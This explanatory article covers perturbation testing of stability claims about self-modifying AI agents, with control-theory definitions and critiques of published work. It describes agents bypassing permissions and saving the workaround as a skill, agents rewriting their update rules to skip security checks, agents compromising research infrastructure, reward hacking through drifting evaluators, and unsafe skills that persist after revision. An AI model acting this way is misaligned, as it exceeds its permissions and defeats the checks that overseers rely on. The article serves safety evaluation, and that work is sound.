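# Perturbation testing of stability claims about self-modifying and recursive AI systems

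## Self-modifying systems and the claims made about their stability

A self-modifying AI system changes parts of itself, such as its prompt, memory, code or neural network weights, and keeps the change. Theorists wrote about agents that rewrite their own code long before anyone could build a useful one. Large language models made the idea practical, because a model that can write code and instructions can also write its own. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate their own training data, accumulate reusable experience and revise their own tools, and some that help improve the procedures for building their successors.

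Developers sometimes claim that a self-modifying system remains stable while it changes. A complete stability claim specifies a property (such as a low error rate or obedience to access permissions), the limits within which the property stays, the number of rounds of change, and the disturbances under which the claim holds. The disturbances are the easiest part for developers to leave out. In perturbation testing, a tester supplies them by deliberately changing something, then observes what happens to the property.

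### Loops, kept changes and editable updaters

In the simplest arrangement, a recursive loop, a model's output becomes part of its next input and the system itself does not change. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran such loops for 30 steps on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Some loops added each new output to the end of a growing transcript, and others replaced the earlier text with the latest output. The weights and the rule for assembling the next input stayed the same throughout, so clearing the text would have restored the starting condition. Such loops still often settle into recognisable patterns, and a passage inserted at one step can affect what the model writes many steps later.

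Clearing the text does not undo changes that a system has saved. These may include a note in a memory file, a skill (a stored procedure for use in later tasks), a line in its prompt or an adjustment to its weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, separates changes to the underlying model's parameters from changes to its scaffolding, the software around the model that stores memory and calls tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) changes the scaffolding. According to *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it starts from a single coding agent, repeatedly generates altered versions of the agent's code, evaluates them, and stores the successful ones in an archive from which later versions descend. The system cannot modify the handcrafted mechanism that reads past results and the current code and writes the instruction about what to change next.

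Hyperagents, the 2026 successor, removes this restriction. It combines a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies agents and generates new ones, in one editable program. Since the meta agent is part of the program it edits, it can rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple setup, a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for inspecting and editing files. Over successive generations, the programs acquired persistent memory and a way of tracking their own performance. The researchers then transferred hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics tasks to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. The procedure for making improvements had itself improved, which *A Survey on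 Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats as the defining feature of recursive self-improvement.

These boundaries are less clear in practice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that edits the code is also the agent being revised, so improving its programming also improves its editing. Zhang and colleagues grant that the system can therefore get better at improving itself, despite its fixed step. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the model weights, the evaluation protocol and the rule for choosing which versions have descendants all stayed fixed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, likewise notes that an editable improver does not imply editable rules of evaluation or acceptance. Readers therefore learn little from the label "self-improving" unless the developer lists what the system can change. Gong and colleagues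 would also list how long a change goes on having effects and how much of the cycle runs without outside intervention, and a system can score high on one of these and low on the others.

### One round of change in symbols

Gong and colleagues also supply a notation that fits every case above. Let $S_t$ be the state of the system at round $t$, meaning everything that persists: memory, skills, tools, instructions, weights. Let $X_t$ be the experience available in that round, including the text the model has in view. The updater $U_t$ turns these into a set of candidate changes $D_t$. The evaluator $J_t$, which may be a test suite, a score or a human judge, guides the selection of one candidate, $\Delta_t$, and the function $F$ applies it. Slightly simplified:

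$$D_t \sim U_t(S_t, X_t), \qquad \Delta_t \sim \mathrm{Select}_{J_t}(D_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the candidate is sampled, so the same state and experience can produce different candidates. An update is one accepted change from $S_t$ to $S_{t+1}$. The formulas do not guarantee that the new state is more capable or safer than the old one.

In Kaplanski's loops, $S_t$ stays fixed and only $X_t$ changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, $S_t$ changes, but the evaluator $J_t$ and the instruction-writing part of the updater $U_t$ do not. In Hyperagents, most of $U_t$ changes too. Once the updater or the evaluator can change, describing $S_t$ alone is incomplete, and anyone testing the system has to track $S_t$, $U_t$ and $J_t$.

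One example of a self-modifying system is a coding agent that edits its own instructions, which are a file of advice in plain English. After each batch of programming tasks, a language model proposes edits to the file, a test suite scores the agent under each edited version, and the best-scoring file becomes part of the agent's next state. Gong and colleagues describe how such an agent can go wrong. It meets a permission error, finds a workaround that bypasses the permission, finishes the task and earns a high score. The failure ends there if nothing persists, but if the workaround enters the file as general advice on repairs, the agent applies it in later tasks without the circumstances of the original case, and a model trained on those tasks may learn to do the same. Worse, the agent might revise the procedure that admits new advice so that it skips the security checks, and many later updates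 would then skip them too.

### Self-modification in the laboratories by late 2026

AI laboratories are the most consequential case because their models now do much of the work on their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and adds that "We are not there yet". As of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, it found that this kind of review would have detected about one in three of them. This is a real gain, but it also means that one family of models both writes changes and helps evaluate them, so the writer and reviewer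 may share blind spots. People still choose most of the goals, an area where Anthropic sees large gaps in Claude's judgement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation. The company announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and people set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Claude "leads" 26 percent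 of the company's AI research and development work.

There is little outside confirmation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the pace of work at Anthropic. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Claims in the research literature about what self-modification has achieved are more cautious. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude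 that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce further ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

These figures all concern speed and the division of labour, not stability, and the laboratories do not present them as stability claims. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) is uncertain.

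OpenAI has also had an unplanned disturbance. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it under heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. An incident like this is informative, but nobody chose its size or ran an undisturbed copy for comparison, as researchers can in a planned test.

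### Perturbations, noise tests and adversarial tests

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the system or its surroundings, made to see how the system responds. Suppose that at round 10 a tester inserts one false sentence into the coding agent's instruction file, claiming that permission errors on the build server are harmless and the agent may override them. The tester lets the agent keep editing itself for 40 more rounds, the horizon of the test, and counts how often it bypasses a permission. The tester then compares this count with that of a second copy of the agent, which starts from the same state but does not receive the false sentence. The agent may remove the sentence at the next edit, leave it unused in the file, or base further advice on it. The outcome can depend on where the tester put the sentence, how long it was and how many rounds it stayed.

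In a noise test, the tester draws perturbations at random from a stated distribution. For the coding agent, the tester could delete each line of the instruction file with 2 percent probability before every round and reverse each test suite verdict with 1 percent probability. If the violation rate exceeds the claimed limit in five out of two hundred runs, the property fails in an estimated 2.5 percent of runs under accidents of this type and frequency. Anyone who knows the distribution can repeat the experiment. However, random deletion will almost never produce a plausible sentence about the build server, so the test is very unlikely to show how the agent would respond to one.

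An adversarial test searches for the perturbation that does the most damage within a fixed limit, such as 40 added words in a single round. A person or a program writes candidates, measures the violations that follow each one, keeps the most damaging and varies them again. The result is the worst case found, which depends on how hard the tester looked, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Some authors use "adversarial" more loosely. Kaplanski calls text adversarial when its author has crafted it to look like a natural part of the conversation, which does not require a search for maximum damage.

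### A theorem, a quiet record, a push

A theorem can support a stability claim. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early model, the Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues regard such approaches as impractical in real-world settings. Theorems are attractive because they cover cases that nobody has tried, but they do so only where their assumptions hold. Someone might prove that the coding agent never adopts an edit that raises its violation rate, assuming that the test suite detects violations. If the suite rewards finished tasks and overlooks permissions, the proof is still correct but does not apply to this agent. In a self-modifying system, an update can also falsify an assumption that was true when the theorem was proved.

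A record of undisturbed runs is much easier to obtain. The developer starts the system, lets it modify itself for many rounds and reports that performance rose or that nothing went wrong. Hyperagents reports rising performance in coding, paper review, robot reward design and mathematics grading. Its developers note that the task distributions, models and evaluation protocols were all fixed, which limits the scope of the result. Gong and colleagues caution that performance gains do not by themselves establish that a system has remained safe after its changes, and this applies to any such record.

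Kaplanski deliberately perturbed loops that retained only the latest 12,000 characters of transcript. In about 36 percent of runs, an injection of 400 tokens (roughly 300 English words) pushed the loop out of its original pattern, and the loop was still outside it at the final step. That was the highest rate for any dose from 5 to 400 tokens. The result is reported with the injection size, run length, memory rule and criterion for escape, so a reader can tell that it does not cover, for example, an injection of 5,000 tokens or a different model.

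A record of undisturbed operation cannot replace a perturbation test, though developers may be tempted to offer the record instead. If nobody touches a ball, a year of observation gives the same data whether it rests on a hilltop or at the bottom of a bowl. Similarly, suppose that each round multiplies any small deviation from the resting state by a factor $a$, so that $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t$. With no initial deviation, $e_t$ stays at zero whatever the value of $a$, so the record contains no information about $a$. Ten rounds after a push of 0.01, the deviation is about 0.00001 if $a = 0.5$, but about 0.58 and still growing if $a = 1.5$.

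Every run of a system built on a language model contains small disturbances, because the model picks its words partly at random. These disturbances are not trivial. In Kaplanski's main setting, two runs from the same prompt, without outside intervention, ended in different patterns about 35 percent of the time. A long record therefore provides evidence about how the system responds to random variation, but hardly any about how it would respond to a deliberately misleading bug report, which random sampling is unlikely to produce.

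Selection makes the substitution riskier still in a system that modifies itself. The evaluator in the coding example ranks instruction files by their scores in ordinary runs, so it keeps a file that scores 90 but fails badly after a small perturbation over one that scores 89 and recovers. Over many rounds, this selection can move the system from a stable state towards an unstable one while its scores in ordinary runs keep improving.

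## What it means for a changing system to be stable

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, has several definitions of stability, and a system can satisfy one but fail another. Here $x_t$ is the state at round $t$, written as a number or a list of numbers, $|x_t|$ is its distance from a chosen reference state at zero, and $u_t$ is a disturbance that arrives in round $t$. For the coding agent that edits its own instruction file, a tester might define $x_t$ as the agent's rate of permission violations in round $t$ minus its rate at launch.

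### Six definitions and the observations that refute them

**Boundedness** is the weakest requirement. A system is bounded if there is some number $M$ such that $|x_t| \le M$ in every round. If the developer named $M$ in advance, one run that exceeds it refutes the claim. If the developer says only that some limit exists, no finite test can refute the claim, because the limit could be higher than any value observed.

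**Lyapunov stability**, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, adds that small pushes have small effects. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a push size $\delta > 0$ such that

$$|x_0| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |x_t| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

Suppose a system multiplies its deviation by 1.5 each round, but the deviation can never exceed 1 in either direction. The system is bounded but not Lyapunov stable, because even a push of 0.001 grows to the limit within 18 rounds. A tester looks for this pattern, in which ever smaller pushes still carry the system outside the same tolerance. A finite series of pushes shows only what happens at the sizes tried. A developer who wants a testable claim should state a pair of numbers, for example that a push below 0.1 never leads to a deviation above 0.3, which a single run can refute.

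A system is **asymptotically stable** if it is Lyapunov stable and $x_t$ also tends to zero after any sufficiently small push. The return may be very slow. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, discuss the rule $x_{t+1} = x_t/\sqrt{x_t^2+1}$, which always leads back to zero. Starting from 1, it takes 99 rounds to reach 0.1 and 9,999 rounds to reach 0.01. A tester who stopped after 50 rounds would read 0.14 and could not be sure whether the system was returning or had shifted for good. Exponential stability removes this doubt by requiring $|x_t| \le C q^t |x_0|$ for fixed constants $C \ge 1$ and $0 \le q < 1$, so a single reading above that bound refutes the claim.

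All of this concerns a push followed by quiet. **Input-to-state stability**, which *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) traces to work by Sontag in 1989, covers disturbances that keep coming. Geiselhart and Wirth (2014), in *Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems*, give the version for systems that move in rounds:

$$|x_t| \le \beta(|x_0|, t) + \gamma\big(\sup_s |u_s|\big).$$

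The term $\beta$ bounds the effect of the starting deviation and shrinks to zero as the rounds pass. The term $\gamma$ bounds the lasting effect of the disturbances. It depends only on the size of the largest disturbance and is zero when there are none. A tester can refute a claim with a stated $\gamma$ by sustaining a disturbance of fixed size until the starting effect has faded, then finding a deviation above $\gamma$. According to a theorem in *Stability and stabilization*, input-to-state stability in continuous-time systems is equivalent to two simpler conditions together: stability when nothing disturbs the system, and a ceiling on the eventual deviation for each size of disturbance. For these systems, the two conditions can be tested separately, and a failure of either refutes the claim of input-to-state stability.

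**Contraction** compares two copies of the system, $x$ and $y$, instead of comparing one copy with a resting state:

$$|x_t - y_t| \le C q^t\, |x_0 - y_0|.$$

Tran and colleagues prove that, for smooth systems, this condition is equivalent to the more technical definition that engineers use. The condition suits self-modifying systems because a tester can run a perturbed copy beside an unperturbed one without knowing where either should end up. A gap above the bound refutes the claim, but a system can pass the test and still drift without limit. Under the rule $x_{t+1} = x_t/2 - t/2 - 1$, the gap between any two copies halves every round, yet a copy that starts at zero reaches $-10$ after ten rounds and $-1000$ after a thousand. Contraction guarantees a bounded path only if something else keeps the system inside a closed, bounded region. In another of their examples, every run converges on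 a single path, but two copies that start about 3.1 apart can be more than 100 apart one round later. A large temporary gap therefore does not show that the system will fail to return to that path.

**Preservation of a safety property** means that the system stays within a set $G$ of permitted states or actions in every round up to the horizon, under every disturbance in the stated set. How far it moves within $G$ does not matter. A single violation refutes the claim, even if the system later recovers. For example, a coding agent might delete a customer's database in the second round after a push and return to its launch violation rate by the fifth. It would pass a test of return but fail the safety test. Another agent might rewrite its instruction file beyond recognition, failing the test of return, and still pass the safety test because it never bypasses a permission.

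### A recursion with one number

Most of these distinctions appear in a system with a single number. In each round it keeps a fraction $a$ of its deviation and receives a constant disturbance $d$:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + d, \qquad x_t = a^t x_0 + d\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a} \quad (a \ne 1).$$

For $a$ between 0 and 1, the two parts of the solution correspond to the two terms of input-to-state stability. The starting deviation fades as $a^t$, and the disturbance produces a lasting deviation of $d/(1-a)$. The table shows the effect of a single kick of size 1 with no further disturbance, and the effect of a lasting disturbance of 0.1 on a system that starts at zero.

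| $a$ | Kick of 1, after 10 rounds | Kick of 1, after 50 rounds | Lasting 0.1, after 10 rounds | Lasting 0.1, after 50 rounds | Lasting 0.1, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.99 | settles at 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 3.18 | settles at 5.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | grows by 0.1 a round |
| 1.02 | 1.22 | 2.69 | 1.09 | 8.46 | grows without limit |
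| 1.05 | 1.63 | 11.47 | 1.26 | 20.93 | grows without limit |

At $a = 1$ the system is Lyapunov stable when left alone, since the effect of a single kick neither grows nor shrinks. It is not asymptotically stable or input-to-state stable, because the effect of a kick never dies out and a sustained disturbance of only 0.1 eventually carries the system past any limit. Tests that use only single kicks would miss this drift, which engineers also see in adaptive controllers that retune themselves as they run.

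A kick eventually dies out at a value of 0.98 and keeps growing at 1.02, but after ten rounds it has only changed from 1 to 0.82 or 1.22. Suppose that each reading carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both results are then well within the error of a single reading from 1, and the tester needs about 25 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.1. After 100 rounds the kick has become 0.13 or 7.24, and one run would nearly always be enough to tell the two systems apart. Under the lasting disturbance, the systems are even closer after ten rounds, at 0.91 and 1.09. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a system "showed no sign of instability" in a ten-round test, whether its value is above or below 1.

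In a self-modifying system, $a$ can itself change with every update. Suppose it starts at 0.98 and rises by 0.001 a round because the evaluator keeps versions that score a little higher and recover a little worse. A perturbation of size 1 shrinks to 0.81 after 20 rounds, which looks like a slow recovery. Then $a$ rises above 1, and the deviation grows to 1.75 by round 60, which no measurement of the first version could have revealed.

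*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a similar point about improvement. It constructs two self-modifying agents that give the same answers on four tasks, propose the same edits, and reach the same better state after a first, validated update. A second edit then corrects another answer in one agent and changes nothing in the other. Without restrictions on how later versions behave, measurements at the first update therefore guarantee nothing about what happens afterwards. The theorem is about gains in reward, but it holds because the two agents differ only in states they have not yet reached, and that reasoning applies equally to stability.

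### Cases that strain the definitions

The mathematical definition of stability does not require the reference state to be a good one. If the coding agent has learned to bypass permissions, and it relearns the habit whenever somebody deletes the offending line, the habit is asymptotically stable, which is undesirable because corrections do not last. Slaoui (2026), in *S-AI-Recursive*, describes a related problem in a system that refines an answer step by step and must decide when to stop. A detector that checked only whether the state had stopped changing failed on deceptive plateaus, where the state settles before the problem is solved. Also requiring low uncertainty made the detector resistant to these plateaus but gave no comparable advantage under uniform random noise, presumably because the noise corrupted all of its signals at once. Developers therefore need evidence beyond convergence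 to show that a system has settled in the right state.

A system's outputs can also stay steady while its stored parameters change. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as change in a network's internal representation of a task while its performance on that task stays the same. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) examines this drift in artificial networks that learn a series of tasks. With experience replay, in which a network retrains on stored examples, the networks kept their performance on earlier tasks, but their internal representations of those tasks grew less and less similar to the originals. Strongly anchoring the weights almost stopped the drift but also limited later learning.

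Such a network is stable if $x_t$ is its accuracy, but $x_t$ may not even be bounded if it is the list of weights. It would be unreasonable to demand fixed weights, since learning anything new appears to require some internal change. That change can still matter, because it can alter how the system responds to the next disturbance. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) documents this in agents that train together with a bank of stored skills. These agents are usually evaluated with the final bank from training, but after deployment people rewrite, add and remove skills. The agents became more sensitive to such edits as joint training went on, which a developer who tracked only the score on the unedited bank would have missed.

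No definition of stability works if the evaluator drifts along with the system. If the true deviation grows by 0.1 a round and the evaluator's zero point moves with it by the same amount, the measured deviation is always zero. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and an evaluator that adapt too closely to each other, without outside grounding, can end up relying on the same shortcuts.

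Freezing the evaluator is an obvious remedy that can reduce performance. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent's final performance dropped when researchers froze only the critic that diagnoses its failures during training. In two simulated environments, performance fell below that of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The researchers suspect that the frozen critic was diagnosing mistakes the agent no longer made.

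An evaluator that never changes can still approve a series of updates that each make the system worse. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model agents as programs and the evaluator as a procedure that must always finish and give a verdict. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a bounded test and lowers the true score. They also prove that no such evaluator can, in full generality, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof builds a program that runs the evaluator on its own code, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. These are existence results, so they leave open how often real updates behave like this, but they show that a system is not necessarily stable just because each update passed its test. It is sounder to let the training evaluator adapt and to measure the claimed property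 with a separate check that the system cannot edit and that is not used to select updates.

A system that improves raises a different difficulty, because measuring it against its starting point counts every gain as a deviation. The usual solution is to measure it against a moving reference $\bar{x}_t$, the path the system would have followed undisturbed, and check whether $x_t - \bar{x}_t$ shrinks. In practice, an unperturbed copy provides that path. But as the runaway example showed, closeness to a moving path is reassuring only if the path itself is acceptable, so the stability claim also needs a safety property with fixed limits.

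### The unit threshold of recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a moving reference to AI research as a whole. The model covers the people, computers and AI systems that together produce the next AI systems. Its state is research capability, measured by how much the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. Let $\xi$ be a small deviation from the expected path of capability, for instance an unexpected improvement in a coding model. Near that path it obeys

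$$\dot{\xi}(t) = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v g\,\xi(t-\tau), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

Here $v$ is the speed of progress, and $\sigma$ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. The gain $g$ measures how much an improvement raises later research productivity, minus losses in testing and integration, and $\tau$ is the delay before the benefit returns. The effect of a small improvement fades over successive development cycles if the ratio $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. This threshold corresponds to $a = 1$ in the recursion.

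The speed $v$ multiplies both terms, so it does not affect which side of the threshold the system is on. The pace of progress is therefore only weak evidence for or against self-amplification. The delay $\tau$ limits the growth rate, which cannot exceed $\ln(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}})/\tau$ however high research throughput is. With a ratio of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the deviation takes at least 1.9 years to double, so a short test could easily miss the growth.

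This local analysis assumes a small deviation and coefficients that change slowly while the deviation plays out. A system that rewrites its own research methods could violate both assumptions. Burtsev notes that a ratio above 1 does not imply indefinite growth, because if research within one paradigm approaches a limit, $\sigma$ rises and the ratio falls back below 1. Feedback can also matter when the ratio stays below 1. In one illustrative scenario the ratio never reaches 1, yet the model reaches its threshold for superintelligence about 22 years earlier with feedback than without it. The single-actor ratio can also mislead when organisations learn from one another. In a scenario with competing blocs, each bloc's own ratio is below 1, but the network they form has a ratio of about 1.15.

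No one has yet estimated the gain or the rate of hardening directly, and the values in the scenarios are assumptions. A perturbation test would have to introduce an improvement, follow its effect through several development cycles, and compare the results with an undisturbed control, which is hardly possible for an entire research ecosystem. The model also tracks only capability, so a ratio below 1 would not show that successive systems keep to their permissions.

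### SAHOO as a published stability claim

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) present a framework for keeping a system aligned while it improves itself, and describe its results as systematic validation. They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on 189 tasks: 63 programming problems, 63 questions that invite common misconceptions and 63 mathematics problems. Each task ran for up to 20 cycles. In each cycle, the model answered, the framework assessed the answer, and the assessment went into an "improvement prompt" for the next attempt. The appendix calls the result an improved model but describes no retraining of the weights, so the experiment is closer to a recursive loop than to a system that rewrites itself.

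The framework's central measure, the Goal Drift Index, compares the current response with the first one. It is a weighted sum of four differences:

- meaning, from the distance between numerical representations of the two texts (weight 0.38)
- the spread of recent responses (0.29)
- structure, such as length and the presence of code blocks (0.21)
- word frequencies (0.12)

The researchers chose the weights and the critical threshold of 0.44 using a small calibration set in which people had labeled the responses that drifted. Comparing with the first response instead of the previous one is sensible, because it can reveal a large total change even when each step is small. But the index has the difficulty with improvement described above, since a model that replaces a wrong solution with a right one also moves away from its first response. As the researchers acknowledge, if the first response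 was already misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad baseline.

Quality rose by 18.3 percent on programming, 16.8 percent on mathematics and 3.8 percent on truthfulness. The mean index was between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas. All 170 violations of the stated constraints occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications. The threshold is less than one standard deviation (0.120) above the overall mean of 0.335, although Sahoo and colleagues describe the mean drift as well below the threshold.

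The theoretical part includes a contraction result. If $\Delta_c$ is drift at cycle $c$ and $\mu$ is the average gain in quality per cycle, expected drift approximately follows

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{c+1}] \approx L\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c] + L\mu, \qquad \lim_{c\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c] = \frac{L\mu}{1-L} \quad \text{if } L < 1.$$

This is the one-number recursion with $a = L$ and $d = L\mu$. The researchers assume that $L$ is below 1 but never measure it. The reported average gain of 0.088 over about 8.8 cycles gives $\mu \approx 0.01$. Drift would then settle at 0.09 if $L = 0.9$, but at 0.99, more than twice the threshold, if $L = 0.99$. The preceding proposition in the same appendix offers less assurance, since its bound allows drift to grow in proportion to the number of cycles for as long as quality keeps rising, which is how the recursion behaves at $a = 1$.

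The experiment could hardly have filled this gap, because the design stops a run once its index passes the threshold. Under the same rule, the recursion with $d = 0.1$ would stop in round 6 for $a = 0.9$ and in round 5 for $a = 1.05$, when each passes 0.44. The first system would have settled at 1.0 and the second would have grown without limit, but both records end before the difference shows. Stopping is a reasonable safeguard in deployment, but in an experiment it removes the observations that would show whether a system settles. It also helps to keep the average drift low.

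Drift trended upward in 68 of the 189 tasks, or 36 percent. The average slope over all tasks was 0.0509, presumably per cycle, which would add about 1.0 to the index over 20 cycles. But the plotted averages rise early and level off by cycles 3 to 5, so the slope may mostly reflect the early rise. Finding out whether drift also levels off in the 68 tasks would require running them for longer without the drift rule.

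The reported figures also conflict. One sentence gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 percent but the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5 percent. A later passage repeats 91.5 percent, the results table has 91.0 percent, and a figure caption has 72.5 percent of tasks failing to converge. "Converged" here means that quality changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, so even the highest figure would show only that the answers had stopped getting better or worse. The total of 3,780 cycles is 20 for each of the 189 tasks, the total expected if no run stopped early, although most supposedly did. One task accounts for 117 regressions in at most 20 cycles. Until the researchers reconcile these numbers, it is unclear how often the stopping rules took effect.

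*SAHOO* reports no perturbation test in its main text or eight appendices. The researchers resampled their data to estimate the uncertainty of the index, but they never altered a prompt, a response or an assessment to see whether the loop recovered. They place resistance to adversarial manipulation outside the scope of the work. They also ran no comparison without the safeguards, and say only that a system without them would probably drift more. *SAHOO* therefore provides a record of undisturbed runs and a useful way of monitoring them. To test the contraction claim, the researchers could insert a false assessment at cycle 3 in half of the runs, switch off the drift rule, and measure whether the gap between disturbed and undisturbed copies had shrunk by cycle 20.

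## Where a perturbation enters and whether it stays

Inserting a false assessment into a loop like SAHOO's disturbs the evaluator. A disturbance can also enter a self-modifying system at five other points, and a system may withstand it at one point but fail at another.

| Entry point | Example of a perturbation | Unit of size | How the effect can outlast its source | What a passed test supports |
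|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | A misleading web page in the agent's search results | Tokens, and rounds in view | The agent saves something it took from the page | The agent resists such text while the text is in view |
| Memory and skills | A false note or an unsafe stored procedure | Entries changed, and how often later tasks load them | Later tasks load the entry, and new entries build on it | Later tasks do not act on such entries |
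| Weights | Fine-tuning on flawed examples, or a direct change to parameters | Size of the change relative to the original weights, or number of training steps | The change stays until someone restores an earlier copy | The property survives a weight change of that kind and size |
| Self-generated training data | Output from a model with an unwanted trait | Number of examples, and their share of the training set | The next model trains on it | The next model does not show the traits the tester measured |
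| Evaluator | A judge that overlooks permission violations | Share of verdicts that change | The versions it accepted remain after someone corrects it | Selection under that error does not let harmful versions through |
| Update procedure | A rule for saving skills that skips a security check | Share of identical proposals that it now treats differently | Every later update goes through the changed rule | Later updates still meet the limits under the changed rule |

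Sizes in different rows are not comparable, because the agent may read a 400-token passage in the input once but load a 400-token skill in every later task. Gong and colleagues also count computing hardware as an entry point, since AI systems have begun to help design it.

### Forgetting a workaround or storing it

Suppose the coding agent finds its permission-bypassing workaround on a page in its search results. One copy uses the workaround once and saves nothing, while another also saves it as a general repair skill that later versions inherit. Both copies behave identically during the task, so the difference cannot be detected by testing only their immediate response.

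Let $r(S, X)$ be the share of test tasks on which an agent with saved state $S$ and input $X$ bypasses a permission. A prime marks a copy that saw the page. Its difference from an unexposed copy splits into two parts:

$$r(S',X') - r(S,X) = \underbrace{r(S',X') - r(S',X)}_{\text{page in view}} + \underbrace{r(S',X) - r(S,X)}_{\text{saved state}}$$

Removing the page makes $X'$ equal to $X$, so the part due to the page in view vanishes. Any difference that remains must have come through the saved state. This reasoning requires complete removal: a new session, with no conversation history, cached files or logs that repeat the page. The tester then lets both copies go through $h$ more updates and measures the carried effect again:

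$$C_h = r(S'_{t+h}, X) - r(S_{t+h}, X)$$

Suppose an unexposed agent bypasses permissions on 2 percent of test tasks, and both exposed copies do so on 40 percent while the page is in view. After the page is removed, the copy that saved nothing returns to 2 percent, so $C_0 = 0$. The copy with the skill is still at 30 percent, so $C_0$ is 28 percentage points. Five updates later, its rate might be 4 percent because newer skills have displaced the old one, or 35 percent because other skills have incorporated it. Either outcome is compatible with the same $C_0$, so the test has to continue through several updates. The unexposed copy has to go through them too, since ordinary updating can also change the violation rate.

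Gong and colleagues describe a protocol of this kind with a further stage. After repairing the agent, for instance by deleting the skill, the tester resumes the updates and checks whether the behaviour returns. To find which channel carried the effect, the tester can also compare the agent with a copy that has one channel frozen, such as writing to memory. If both copies replay the same series of tasks, the comparison isolates the effect of updating. If each copy's actions shape its later tasks, the result also includes changes in what the agent later experiences.

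### Memory and skills

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran nearly all of this test in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. They tested 21 combinations of four agent programs, all using the same language model, and several methods of saving skills. Each combination ran 25 episodes of 21 tasks. Batches of three malicious tasks alternated with batches of three related benign ones, and the agent updated its skills after every batch. The researchers then erased everything except the skill library and gave the agent three benign tasks in a new session.

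All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Replacing the malicious batches with benign ones lowered the average rate of harm in the new session from 13.1 percent to 1.5 percent. The researchers also varied the order of the batches in two combinations. The final rate was similar whether the malicious batches came last or were followed by three benign batches and their updates, so the unsafe procedures had survived several rounds of ordinary revision.

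A skill library could contain unsafe skills even when the rate of harm was low. On an agent called OpenClaw, one method wrote very general unsafe skills that no task in the new session retrieved. A tester who counted only harmful actions would have recorded zero, although a different task might have loaded those skills. Testers should therefore inspect the saved state as well as the behaviour. Mao and colleagues also built a defence that checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. On OpenClaw, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but the share of benign tasks completed also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 percent.

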